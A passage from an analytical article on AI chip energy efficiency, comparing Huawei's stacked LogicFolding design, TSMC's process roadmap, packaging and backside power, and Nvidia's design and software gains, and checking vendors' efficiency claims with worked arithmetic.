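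Tests of the phone suggest a real gain, but a smaller one than Huawei reports for individual parts of the chip. *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026) reports that the Mate 90 Pro Max ran for 9 hours 56 minutes in a battery test, 21 per cent longer than its predecessor. Its battery is 13 per cent larger, so the phone drew only about 6 per cent less power on average. The screen and radio use much of a phone's energy, so the processor's power use probably fell by a larger percentage. In the game Genshin Impact, at its own resolution and settings, the phone drew 4.2 watts and came close to the efficiency of an iPhone 17 Pro Max. That is impressive for a company without access to the best manufacturing equipment. But the test can't separate the effect of folding from the effects of other design changes.

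Huawei has given much less evidence for AI data centres. The first paper says that moving data uses over 80 per cent of the energy in a large AI cluster, but it gives no source. Nvidia's Rubin rack can serve as a rough check. Its processors use about 166 of its 227 kilowatts. If they divide their energy as the B200 did in the test by Liu and colleagues, 136 kilowatts are used for something other than moving data, so moving data takes at most 40 per cent of the rack's power. Huawei's figure is therefore implausible for training on Nvidia's equipment, though it is close to the 83 per cent in the example of long conversations. Huawei's clusters may also use more energy for communication, because they connect larger numbers of weaker chips.

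Huawei says Unified Bus, its new way of connecting AI chips, cuts the delay in reaching another chip's memory from tens of microseconds to about 0.1 microseconds. If that is true in everyday use, it would help with the kind of waiting that Adiletta and colleagues found on H100s. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in its AI processors until about 2030.

### Zhang's reply

In Amsterdam, Zhang said of Huawei's plan that "the concept has been around in this industry for long enough". According to CNA, he described it as mostly integrating components more closely, for example by stacking them.

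He has good evidence for this. Caixin's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) points out that AMD began selling processors with extra memory stacked on top in 2021, and that TSMC and Intel have offered 3D packaging for years. Hutcheson's analysis for the research firm TechInsights, *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), also found "little new here". The link between wire length and delay is standard in textbooks on circuit design.

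Zhang's reply is less convincing about the details. AMD's design adds a separate block of memory to a processor that already works without it. Huawei splits individual parts of the processor across two layers, which needs much denser connections and design software that hardly exists yet. Zhang also spoke before anyone outside Huawei could examine the chip, and TSMC sells a competing technology.

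### How closer integration saves energy

TSMC has three main ways of shortening connections, and they apply at different distances.

#### Side by side

In a CoWoS package, data travels a few millimetres between processor and memory instead of several centimetres across a circuit board. The shorter wires hold less charge, and weaker circuits can drive them. The wires are also very fine, so designers can use thousands of slow ones instead of a few fast ones that use more energy per bit.

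This is one reason HBM takes 3.4 picojoules per bit while the memory in Horowitz's table took at least 20. But CoWoS has already achieved most of the saving available between the memory and the processor. In the Harvard model, that link takes 0.25 picojoules per bit, or 7 per cent of HBM3e's total. In another breakdown that Adiletta and colleagues cite, the link takes 14 per cent and movement inside the memory stack takes 74 per cent. They propose smaller stacks with shorter internal wires, which would use 1.45 picojoules per bit but cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

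In an independent test of the B200, which has two processor dies in one package, Liu and colleagues found that traffic between the dies took 3.1 per cent of the energy. TSMC (2026) said in April that it plans to produce packages with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks in 2028. These packages will keep more traffic off the circuit board, but TSMC gave no figure for the energy saved.

#### One on top of another

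SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking chips, shortens the path further. Passing a bit through one layer of a memory stack takes about as much energy as sending it along 0.74 millimetres of wire, so stacking saves energy wherever it replaces a longer wire. TSMC expects to stack one A14 chip on another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as with N2. This figure relates to how much data can pass between the chips and doesn't measure the energy used per bit.

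Stacking also solves a problem of geometry. Memory now connects along the edge of the die, and doubling the width of a square die quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the edge. He Tingbo uses this to argue that memory, power and optical links will all have to move above or below the processor. Adiletta and colleagues propose solving the same problem by splitting the processor into many small dies, which would have ten times as much edge for memory as an H100.

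Reading memory takes energy even when the memory is right beside the arithmetic circuits. *Sangam* (2025) simulated a small language model running on memory chips with their own arithmetic circuits. Computing and communication took about 5 to 20 per cent of the energy, and reading the memory cells took the rest.

#### Light

In an ordinary data centre, an electrical signal crosses the circuit board to a plug-in module, which turns it into light. The signal weakens on the way, so the module needs extra circuits to restore it. Co-packaged optics puts the converter inside the chip package, a few centimetres or less from the processor. TSMC says its version, which was due to enter production in 2026, doubles power efficiency compared with a plug-in module and cuts the delay to a tenth. The comparison is TSMC's own and doesn't include a figure in picojoules per bit.

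The saving is small compared with the processor's power use. An AI chip that sends 8 terabits per second through plug-in modules would need five of Nvidia's 30-watt modules, which together use 150 watts. Halving that would save 75 watts, about 3 per cent of Rubin's 2,300 watts. The same change at the other end of the links would save another 75 watts. Optics may matter more for connecting thousands of processors quickly than for saving electricity.

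### Heat, yield and repair

Stacking puts two sources of heat under one cooler. Rubin already gives off about 144 watts per square centimetre, so two such dies stacked together would give off about 288. The layer farther from the cooler also has to lose its heat through the other one. Microsoft's laboratory method of running liquid through the silicon could in principle remove that much heat, but an ordinary cold plate would have difficulty doing so. Huawei reduced the problem by running its NPU at a much lower voltage, which is harder in an AI processor because buyers want maximum speed.

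Caixin blames heat and cost for the failure of Intel's Lakefield, an early stacked processor for laptops that appeared in only two products.

Manufacturing is harder too. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections between the Kirin's silicon and the base it sits on, which take up 8 per cent of the lower layer's usable area. Huawei says that fewer than 100 in a million of these connections fail and that it can repair 99.9 per cent of the failures by switching to spares. At 100 failures per million, an average chip would have eight faulty connections before repair, so almost no chip would work without spares. After repair, about one chip in 125 would still have a fault. Huawei's claim of nearly 100 per cent yield is therefore plausible for these connections, but outsiders haven't confirmed it. Huawei uses LogicFolding only in its most expensive phones, which may mean that it is still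 costly or that supply is limited.

Larger packages have a similar problem. TSMC's planned package with ten compute dies and 20 memory stacks has 30 expensive parts. If attaching each one succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of the packages have no faults. Manufacturers can test the parts beforehand and include spare circuits, but they can't easily remove a bad memory stack afterwards. Packaging capacity and memory are already scarce, so every failure also wastes parts that another customer is waiting for.

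Putting optics inside the chip package also makes data centre repairs harder. A technician can replace a plug-in optical module in minutes, but if optics inside a package fail, the owner may have to replace the whole package. Designers can keep the lasers, which fail most often, in a separate plug-in part.

### Where this view differs from Zhang's

Zhang himself named packaging, stacking and photonics as ways to improve efficiency, so he agrees with Huawei about the techniques. But export controls prevent Huawei from buying the machines needed for the densest processes, which gives it a strong incentive to say that density matters less. TSMC doesn't need to choose between better transistors and closer integration because it sells both.

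They differ more over what the techniques are for. Zhang presents them as ways to save energy, while Huawei wants above all to save time. Huawei's emphasis is better for a chip that is producing tokens well below its power limit, because shorter delays would let the same hardware serve more people. For a chip that is training a model and already at its power limit, saving energy also saves time, as the B200 test showed.

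Much of the remaining energy is also outside TSMC's control. The memory makers design the wires inside HBM, and how far data travels within a processor depends on Nvidia's layout. But TSMC's transistors are at least as important when chips are stacked. Two layers under one cooler can each give off only about half as much heat as a single layer could, so customers who want stacked AI processors will need transistors that use less energy.

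## How much energy a new TSMC process saves

Moving a chip to a new generation of TSMC's transistors cuts its power use by 25 to 30 per cent if its speed stays the same. Several reports in 2026 overstated the next generation's gain by adding together two benefits that TSMC offers as alternatives.

### TSMC's figures

TSMC describes each process by its gains over an older one:

| New process | Compared with | Speed gain at equal power | *or* power saving at equal speed | Density gain | Volume production |
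|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% | 25–30% | over 15% | end of 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | 8–10% | due late 2026 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 2–3% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | close to 20% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | 6% less area | 2029 |
| A12 | A14 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

N3E and N2P are refined versions of N3 and N2. The A14 figures come from TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, and the N2U and A13 figures come from a TSMC announcement in April. The A16 row comes from VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), which summarizes a paper by TSMC's engineers.

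A designer who moved a chip from N3E to N2 and then to A14, taking the power saving each time, would cut the power needed for the same work by 44 to 51 per cent. The chip would do 1.8 to 2 times as much work per joule after about five years, a gain of 12 to 15 per cent a year.

Most of the table is still a forecast. In July Wei said an internal A14 test chip had shown "close to 90% device performance", which presumably means its transistors performed about 10% below target.

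A finished AI processor will also save less than the table suggests, because a new process improves only the silicon TSMC makes with it. If the memory stacks use 20 per cent of a package's power and don't improve, a 30 per cent saving on everything else lowers the total by 24 per cent. TSMC's engineers measured A16's gains on an ARM core, a general-purpose processor used in phones and servers. An AI chip has a different mix of circuits and may gain more or less.

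### The "or" in the A14 claim

Sterling reported that A14 would cut power consumption by up to 30 per cent compared with N2 "while delivering more than 20% higher computing performance". TrendForce repeated this the next day. If a chip achieved both gains at once, it would do 1.2 ÷ 0.7 = 1.71 times as much work per joule. By TSMC's own figures, it would do at most 1.43 times as much, and only if it ran no faster.

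The 20 per cent is probably a density figure that was mistaken for a performance figure somewhere between Zhang and the published article. According to UDN's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*, TSMC said in 2025 that A14 would have over 20 per cent more logic density, and would be up to 15 per cent faster at the same power or use up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed.

Adding circuits can improve a chip's performance, but it uses up part of the power saving. A designer who fits 20 per cent more circuits into the same area and runs them at the old speed gets up to 20 per cent more work. Each circuit uses 30 per cent less power, so the whole chip uses 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of the old amount. That is a saving of 16 per cent, about half what Sterling reported.

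The designer can also choose a point between the two options. By the rule that power grows with the cube of clock speed, a chip that needs 70 per cent of the old power at the old speed could run like this:

| Speed (N2 = 1) | Power (N2 = 1) | Work per joule (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 1.76 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 1.20 | 1.21 | 0.99 |

Running the same circuits 20 per cent faster would thus take about 21 per cent more power than N2. The cube rule also explains why TSMC's power figures are so much larger than its speed figures. Under the rule, a power saving of 25 to 30 per cent is equivalent to 10 to 13 per cent more speed, close to the 10 to 15 per cent that TSMC claims for A14. For N2U the rule gives about 3 to 4 per cent more speed, which matches TSMC's claim. The power and speed figures describe a single improvement, which the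 designer can use either to save power or to run the chip faster.

A16 fits the rule less well. Its power saving should convert into 6 to 8 per cent more speed, but TSMC claims 8 to 10. *TSMC unveils 1.6nm process technology with backside power delivery*, a 2024 report by Tom's Hardware, gave the speed gain at the same voltage, whereas the conference summary gives it at the same power. A chip that runs faster at the same voltage normally draws more power, so the older wording would explain the gap. But the rule is only approximate. It also doesn't fit Intel's claims for its 18A-P process, which are 9 per cent more speed at equal power or over 18 per cent better energy efficiency at equal speed.

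### Where the savings come from

#### Nanosheets

Current in a transistor flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and an electrode called the gate turns the current on and off. In N3 the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In N2 and its successors it is a stack of flat sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gives the gate better control, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Engineers can then lower the threshold voltage a little, and the supply voltage with it, without increasing the leakage.

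The 60-millivolt minimum set by temperature limits the gain. IBM's experimental nanosheet transistors, also described in the VLSI Symposium summary, need about 70 millivolts. The best fin-shaped transistors were already near that level, so nanosheets cannot bring back the steady fall in voltage that ended in the 2000s.

A small drop in voltage saves a lot of energy. To get the full 30 per cent saving from voltage alone, a designer would have to lower the supply from 0.75 to 0.63 volts. If smaller transistors and shorter wires also cut capacitance by 10 per cent, lowering it to 0.66 volts is enough.

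Sheets also come in more sizes than fins. A designer who wanted more current from a fin transistor had to add a whole fin, but a sheet can be made slightly wider or narrower. Narrow sheets use less energy because they hold less charge. The designer can keep wide sheets for the few circuits that set the chip's speed.

#### Power through the back of the wafer

On an ordinary chip, power and signals share the wiring layers above the transistors. UDN's *台積電 A16 製程將量產 法人預期這幾檔供應鏈可望受惠* explains that the wires' resistance rises as they get thinner, and that the power wires take up room the signal wires need. A16 is TSMC's first process to move the power wires to the other side of the silicon, where they can be short and thick. TSMC calls this Super Power Rail, and A12 will add it to the A14 family.

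Suppose the transistors need at least 0.70 volts and the power wiring loses up to 50 millivolts, so the supply has to be 0.75 volts. If backside wiring halves the loss, the supply can drop to 0.725 volts. A circuit that draws the same current as before then uses 3 per cent less power. Most circuits save more, because the 50-millivolt loss is a worst case and they usually receive nearly the full supply voltage. Their switching power is proportional to the square of that voltage, so it falls by almost 7 per cent.

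On these assumptions, the lower voltage loss explains less than half of A16's 15 to 20 per cent power saving. The rest would have to come from shorter signal wires, now that the front of the chip has more room, and from the transistors, which TSMC improved at the same time. How much backside power saves by itself therefore can't be worked out from the published figures.

TSMC's version connects the power wiring directly to each transistor. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail* compares it with Intel's PowerVia and one other method and finds that it saves the most area. It is also harder to make, because the factory has to bond the wafer to a second one, grind and polish away nearly all the original silicon, etch contacts through what remains and add metal. EEDesignIt's *TSMC Unveils 1.6nm Process Technology* says TSMC left the feature out of N2P because of the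 expense.

Putting the power wiring on the back of a chip saves power overall, but it also makes the hottest parts of the chip harder to cool. The back of an ordinary chip is a thick slab of silicon that faces the cooler and spreads heat sideways. With power wiring there instead, heat has to leave through the signal wiring and the insulation around it. If these layers are five micrometres thick and conduct heat one-sixtieth as well as silicon, they add only about 3 degrees at Rubin's average of 144 watts per square centimetre. At a hot spot that gives off ten times the average, they would add almost 30 degrees, which is more than half of Rubin's 55-degree allowance with warm-water cooling.

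Designers moving a chip from N2P to A16 also have to redo the whole power network and use new software that takes heat into account when it places circuits. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*, TSMC's Ken Wang called moving the logic layout "quite straightforward".

If scarce electricity were driving customers' choices, they should be rushing to adopt backside power. An analyst asked Wei about this in October. According to UDN, he replied that TSMC considers electricity supply when it assesses demand, but that whether a product uses the feature depends on that product's needs. Some AI processors may use it, while iPhones do not.

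#### Tuning the process and the design together

Designers build most of a chip from ready-made memory blocks and small circuits called standard cells. TSMC's engineers adjust these and the manufacturing steps together, a method the industry calls design-technology co-optimisation. N2U relies on this method and uses 8 to 10 per cent less power with almost no gain in density, so a process can become more efficient without making circuits much smaller.

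TSMC's example at the June conference was a block of on-chip memory made with N2-generation transistors. Reading a distant row in such a block takes longer than reading a near one, and an ordinary design holds every row open for about as long as the slowest row takes to read. TSMC's new circuit instead adjusts when each row closes according to its position. With the same transistors, this cut the power used for reading by 8.5 per cent on average, and a similar change cut the power used for writing by up to 15 per cent.

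### What test chips have shown

TSMC has published measurements from another N2-generation test chip, which does arithmetic for neural networks inside its memory. The chip works at less than 0.38 volts. It performs up to 234 trillion operations per joule at 0.5 volts, and up to 512 trillion operations per second per square millimetre at 1.2 volts. It can't achieve both at the same voltage, because raising the voltage makes it faster but less efficient.

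The VLSI Symposium summary doesn't give the chip's power at 1.2 volts, but the voltages allow an estimate. Each operation should take (1.2 ÷ 0.5)² = 5.76 times as much energy as at 0.5 volts, so the chip would do about 41 trillion operations per joule. At 512 trillion operations per second, a square millimetre would then use 12.6 watts, or 1,260 watts per square centimetre, almost nine times Rubin's average. The estimate is rough because it leaves out leakage and assumes that TSMC used the same number format in both tests. It still supports the design claim, because transistors running at this speed across a whole chip would produce far more heat than anyone could remove.

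### Whether to take the power or the speed

The better option depends on what the chip's buyer is short of. The earlier 100-megawatt site gives its AI processors 60 megawatts, enough to run 60,000 chips that each draw 1,000 watts and produce 10,000 tokens per second, for a total of 600 million tokens per second.

If the designer moves this chip from N2 to A14 and gets the largest improvements TSMC claims, the power-saving version would draw 700 watts at the same speed, so it would do 1.43 times the work per watt. The owner would need 85,700 chips to use all 60 megawatts, 1.43 times as many as before. The fast version would still draw 1,000 watts but produce 11,500 tokens per second, so the same 60,000 chips would do 1.15 times the work. At the lower end of TSMC's ranges, the factor would be 1.33 for the power-saving version and 1.10 for the fast one.

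The site's output, in millions of tokens per second, then depends on how many chips the owner can get:

| Chips available | Power-saving version | Fast version | Clock adjusted to the power available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 575 | 575 |
| 60,000 | 600 | 690 | 690 |
| 69,000 | 690 | 690 | 751 |
| 80,000 | 800 | 690 | 822 |
| 85,700 | 857 | 690 | 857 |

The fast version is better for an owner with fewer than 69,000 chips, and the power-saving version is better for an owner with more. An owner with 60,000 power-saving chips would leave 18 megawatts unused while customers waited for tokens. An owner with 85,700 fast chips would have no power for nearly 26,000 of them.

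The last column is for a chip that can run at any speed between the two, up to a cooling limit of 1,000 watts. This chip is never worse than either fixed version, so designers have good reason to let the owner choose the speed. Nvidia apparently does this with Rubin's two power settings. But the designer still has to decide years ahead which cells and how much silicon to use, and a chip built for speed won't match the efficiency of one built to run slowly.

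The power-saving option also costs more, because filling the site takes 25,700 more chips than the fast version needs. At an assumed $30,000 each, the extra chips would cost about $770 million. The extra 167 million tokens per second would bring in around $530 million a year at ten cents per million tokens. That revenue would cover the cost of the extra chips in about a year and a half, not counting the racks and networking around them.

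#### How density changes the answer

A shortage of chips may really be a shortage of wafers, in which case density matters. With A14's extra density, the wafer area that used to yield 60,000 chips would yield about 72,000, which is above the break-even point of 69,000. The power-saving version would produce 720 million tokens per second and the fast version 690 million. So even a customer with a fixed allocation of wafers could sensibly ask for efficiency first, as Zhang says customers do.

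This works only if wafers are what's in short supply. Smaller compute dies need just as much high-bandwidth memory and nearly as much packaging work. If memory supply limits the owner to 60,000 finished processors, the extra dies are useless and the fast version is better again. TSMC will also make few A14 wafers at first, so a customer who switches to A14 early may get less silicon than before.

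The gain also depends on the kind of work. A faster chip produces more tokens only if its circuits limit its speed. While generating text, the H100s that Adiletta and colleagues tested spent much of their time waiting, so faster transistors would not have sped them up much.

Nvidia seems to have put most of its recent process gains into speed and extra circuits, since Rubin's power per transistor is no lower than Blackwell Ultra's at the highest setting. It may have done this because it can't get enough chips, or because it wants to beat AMD on speed.

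### The lithography delay

In April, TSMC decided to put off using ASML's newest lithography machines. Sterling took this as a sign that efficiency was becoming more urgent than making circuitry smaller, but TSMC has given different reasons for the decision.

The new machines have a higher numerical aperture (NA), which means that their optics gather light from a wider angle and can print finer lines. The narrowest line is roughly

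line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

where k depends on the details of the printing process. Both generations of machine use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k at 0.33, raising the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 narrows the line from 13.5 nanometres to about 8.

Two years before the Amsterdam briefing, Zhang objected to the price at the same event, also in Amsterdam. "I like the high-NA EUV's capability, but I don't like the sticker price," he said (Taipei Times, 2024). A machine then cost €350 million. By April 2026 the price was about $400 million, according to Reuters' *TSMC Squeezes Smaller, Faster Chips from Old ASML Gear* (2026).

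TSMC can print finer patterns on the older machines by exposing a layer twice. Two passes through a $200 million machine cost about as much in equipment as one pass through a $400 million machine, if both work at the same speed. The second pass adds steps and more chances for error, so the new machine could still be worthwhile for the hardest layers.

But a High-NA machine prints only half as much area in one exposure, about 4.3 square centimetres. The compute dies planned for Rubin Ultra measure 8 square centimetres, so the factory would have to print each in two halves and line them up almost perfectly. Wei mentioned the half-size field on TSMC's July call and said the company weighs a machine's maturity and cost before using it. The size of the dies that AI customers want, rather than their electricity use, is therefore a reason to wait.

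TSMC is still shrinking its circuits. A13, which it announced on the same day in April, is mainly a 3 per cent shrink of A14 in each direction, made without the new machines. N2U fits Sterling's reading better, since it saves power with hardly any gain in density, but TSMC offers it as a cheaper option alongside the denser processes.

In September TSMC said it would use High-NA machines in volume production from 2030, and that it expected the transistors needed for AI to require them for more and more layers (ASML and TSMC, 2026). The two companies also want to double the width of the masks that carry the pattern, from 6 inches to 12. This would remove the need to print large dies in halves and would lower costs, but they don't expect machines for the larger masks to be ready for production until 2033. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, called the commitment a major shift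 because TSMC had played down the technology for years.

Sterling also treats efficiency and small circuits as alternatives, although shrinking a circuit usually saves energy by reducing its capacitance. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promotes the new machines as a way to make chips "smaller, faster and more energy-efficient".

Intel, by contrast, announced its first high-volume logic product made with High-NA in July, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. It had already introduced backside power with its 18A process, so it is pursuing smaller circuits and better efficiency together. Intel was late to adopt the previous generation of EUV machines and lost its lead to TSMC, which gives it a reason to move early this time. TSMC has more orders than it can fill and risks less by waiting.

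The projected energy saving from Intel's High-NA process is not much larger than TSMC's. The trade article *TSMC has postponed the introduction of High-NA EUV technology* gives a power reduction of 25 to 35 per cent, apparently for Intel's coming 14A process. TSMC expects 25 to 30 per cent from A14 with its existing machines. The companies measure from different starting points, and neither process is in volume production yet.

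## How much efficiency comes from chip design and software

A chip that moves to a new TSMC process does 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per joule if it runs no faster. With two to three years between generations, that comes to 10 to 20 per cent a year. The energy efficiency of AI processors has improved by around 30 per cent a year on the same kind of arithmetic, and by far more counting the switch to numbers with fewer bits. Chip design and software must account for much of the difference.

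### The measured trend

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, puts the gain in energy efficiency for leading chips at roughly 40 per cent a year, with a doubling time of about 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 per cent a year gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. A doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29 per cent a year. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, gave 2.7 years for graphics processors in general and 3.0 for those used in machine learning, so the 2.7 may come from there. According to the 2026 overview, Nvidia's B200 also does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, which works out to 32 per cent a year.

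The data come from Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, which covers more than 180 processors and takes their performance from manufacturers' datasheets. These list the top speed of the arithmetic circuits and the rated power, so the trend describes what chips could do if those circuits were never idle.

The 40 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compared chips on 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 performed 1.4 trillion operations per joule and Meta's MTIA 2.1 trillion. Meta's chip draws far less power than the H100 and runs more slowly, but it doesn't use a newer process.

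SemiAnalysis made a similar comparison using 8-bit arithmetic. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found work per watt rose 47 per cent from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83 per cent from Blackwell to Rubin. Together, these gains raised work per watt by a factor of 2.7 in four years, or 28 per cent a year.

### How designers save energy

#### Fewer bits per number

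A chip can use more or fewer bits to store each of a model's weights. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values, while four bits can represent only 16. Neural networks tolerate such coarse numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained the saving in a May 2026 lecture in Singapore, transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so two 8-bit numbers need 64 combinations and two 4-bit numbers need 16. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. It also halves the energy of moving the numbers.

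Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 16 values. To keep it accurate, Nvidia gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor that fits those values to the group's range. Including the scale factor, each number takes up 4.5 bits. Nvidia also cuts off rare extreme numbers, so that more of the 16 values fall where most of the numbers are. Dally said this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 70 gigabytes at 8 bits to 39 in this format, so the chip also uses less energy reading it from memory.

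#### Matrix units

Before a processor calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on an old 45-nanometre chip, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules. A chip that did only one such calculation per instruction would spend about 95 per cent of its energy on overhead.

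In 2017 Nvidia added circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers in response to one instruction. This takes 128 operations. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so the energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. Dally estimates that overhead is now down to 11 per cent of the total energy, and that removing the rest would raise efficiency by only about 12 per cent.

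#### Skipping zeros

Many of a model's weights are close to zero and contribute little. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half of a model's weights. The developer sets two of every four weights to zero, retrains the model to make up for the loss, and stores the other two with a tag that records their positions. The fixed pattern matters because tracking zeros wherever they occurred used too much energy in Nvidia's earlier experiments.

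Chipmakers often count the skipped multiplications as work done, which doubles the advertised speed. A chip's owner benefits from the skipping only if the developer has prepared the model for it.

### Dally's breakdown

At a chip conference in 2023, Dally divided a thousandfold gain in the top speed of a single Nvidia processor by source. His slides, published by NVIDIA (2023), ended with the H100. A year later he extended the comparison to Blackwell:

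| Source of the gain | Kepler (2012) to H100 | Kepler (2012) to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix units and similar instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| New processes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies instead of one | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Dally rounds the last figure to 5,000, and he used the same breakdown in Singapore in 2026. A 5,000-fold gain is a little over twelve doublings, of which using fewer bits per number accounts for five and new manufacturing processes for 1.6. Power rose about fourfold over the period, so by his figures efficiency improved 1,250-fold, or 81 per cent a year.

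The breakdown matches the gain in speed better than the gain in efficiency. The second die adds speed without saving energy, and the other factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the 1,250-fold efficiency gain that Dally reports. The difference suggests that Nvidia got some of the speed by running each die at higher power.

Dally's threefold gain from manufacturing agrees with TSMC's figures. Nvidia's chips went from 28 nanometres to 16, 7, 5 and then 4. Three full steps with a gain of 1.33 to 1.43 times each, multiplied by the factor of 1.2 that Dally allows for the small last step, give a total gain of 2.8 to 3.5 times. A threefold gain over twelve years is about 10 per cent a year.

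His slides also allow a nearly controlled comparison, because Nvidia made three successive chips with 16-nanometre technology or a close relative of it. The P100 of 2016 could do 21 trillion operations per second, the V100 of 2017 could do 125 trillion, and the Quadro RTX 8000 of 2018 could do 261 trillion. All three drew about 300 watts. The V100's sixfold gain didn't depend on shorter numbers, although its die was a third larger than the P100's. Operations per joule rose about twelvefold in two years with little change in the manufacturing process, which is the best evidence that design can matter more than the process.

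But Nvidia could make that jump only once. Kepler was built for graphics and scientific computing, so the first changes for neural networks were bound to bring large gains. The last step in the table, from the H100 to Blackwell, brought a nearly fivefold gain. A factor of two came from 4-bit numbers, another two from doubling the silicon and 1.2 from the manufacturing process, while matrix units and skipped zeros added nothing further.

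Manufacturing matters more if the number format stays the same. The B200 does about three times as much 16-bit work per watt as the A100. The step from 7 to 5 nanometres, at TSMC's best rate, and the smaller step to 4 would together multiply efficiency by 1.7, which is about half of the improvement when measured in doublings.

### Software that keeps the chip busy

These figures describe top speed, and software determines how close a chip gets to it. A processor that is waiting for data still uses power, because it leaks current and keeps its memory running. Suppose it draws 1,000 watts when calculating and 400 when waiting, and better software raises the share of time it spends calculating from 20 to 60 per cent. The work triples, but average power also rises, from 520 to 760 watts, so work per joule roughly doubles.

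Programmers can reduce the waiting in several ways besides batching. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes software that reads prompts on one group of processors and generates tokens on another, so that neither job holds up the other. The software also sends each request to a processor that already has the earlier part of the conversation in memory, so it doesn't have to be read again. Other software merges many small calculations into one, because starting each calculation takes time.

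Software tuning can make a chip many times faster when the starting point is poor. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), published by an investment firm, reports that an AMD processor went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model between February and May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. Dally said that Nvidia's tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard test within six months of its first results.

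Once engineers have tuned the software, there is much less energy left to save. Liu and colleagues saved only 5.6 per cent on the B200, so a buyer can't expect to repeat a nineteenfold gain on the same chip.

Models also need less arithmetic over time. Dally's example was GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that outperformed another network, VGG, with about a tenth of the operations. He expects more efficient and more specialised models to improve efficiency by another factor of 10 to 100, compared with a factor of 10 from better hardware.

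### What the measurements include

*MLPerf Power* (2024) sets out a standard method for measuring the energy that AI tasks use on machines ranging from microwatt devices to megawatt data centres. Its contributors include engineers from the rival companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, so no single company designed the method.

Nvidia now prefers a newer test, AgentX, run by SemiAnalysis. It replays recorded sessions of a coding agent, with artificial text but the length and timing of the real steps, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. Every system gets the same traffic. The test divides tokens by provisioned megawatts, the power the owner has to reserve for the system, rather than by metered electricity. That suits an owner whose grid connection has no spare capacity, but it doesn't measure how much electricity each token used. In the example of the waiting processor, AgentX would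 show a threefold gain even though the tokens produced per unit of metered electricity would only double.

Google published measurements from its own data centres in August 2025. The median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips gave 0.10 watt-hours. Energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mainly through changes to models and software. One process generation could have accounted for a factor of 1.43 at most. The 33-fold figure compares typical prompts and responses at two dates, and Google changed its models in between, so it doesn't show how much less energy the same calculation took.

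*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This is compatible with Google's figure because it is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Google left out.

| Figure | Energy counted | Hardware | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX (2026) | power reserved for the system | different systems, same traffic | same |
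| Google (2025) | AI chips, other processors, idle machines, cooling | Google's data centres over a year | changed |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | the processor | one B200 | same calculation |
| Ostrovsky (2026) | estimate for one answer plus a share of development | typical for a free chatbot | not fixed |

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, published by Microsoft, found that well-known estimates of energy use that didn't reflect conditions in real services were 4 to 20 times too high. It also estimated that recent advances in models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. The IEA's figure of a tenfold yearly fall in energy per task also combines hardware and software gains, so it can't be compared with a gain from the manufacturing process alone.

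### How a maker gets to 30 times

In August 2026, Nvidia announced that a Vera Rubin rack had produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell Ultra rack on AgentX. Nvidia measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Rubin does 1.83 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Blackwell, which leaves a factor of about 16 unexplained.

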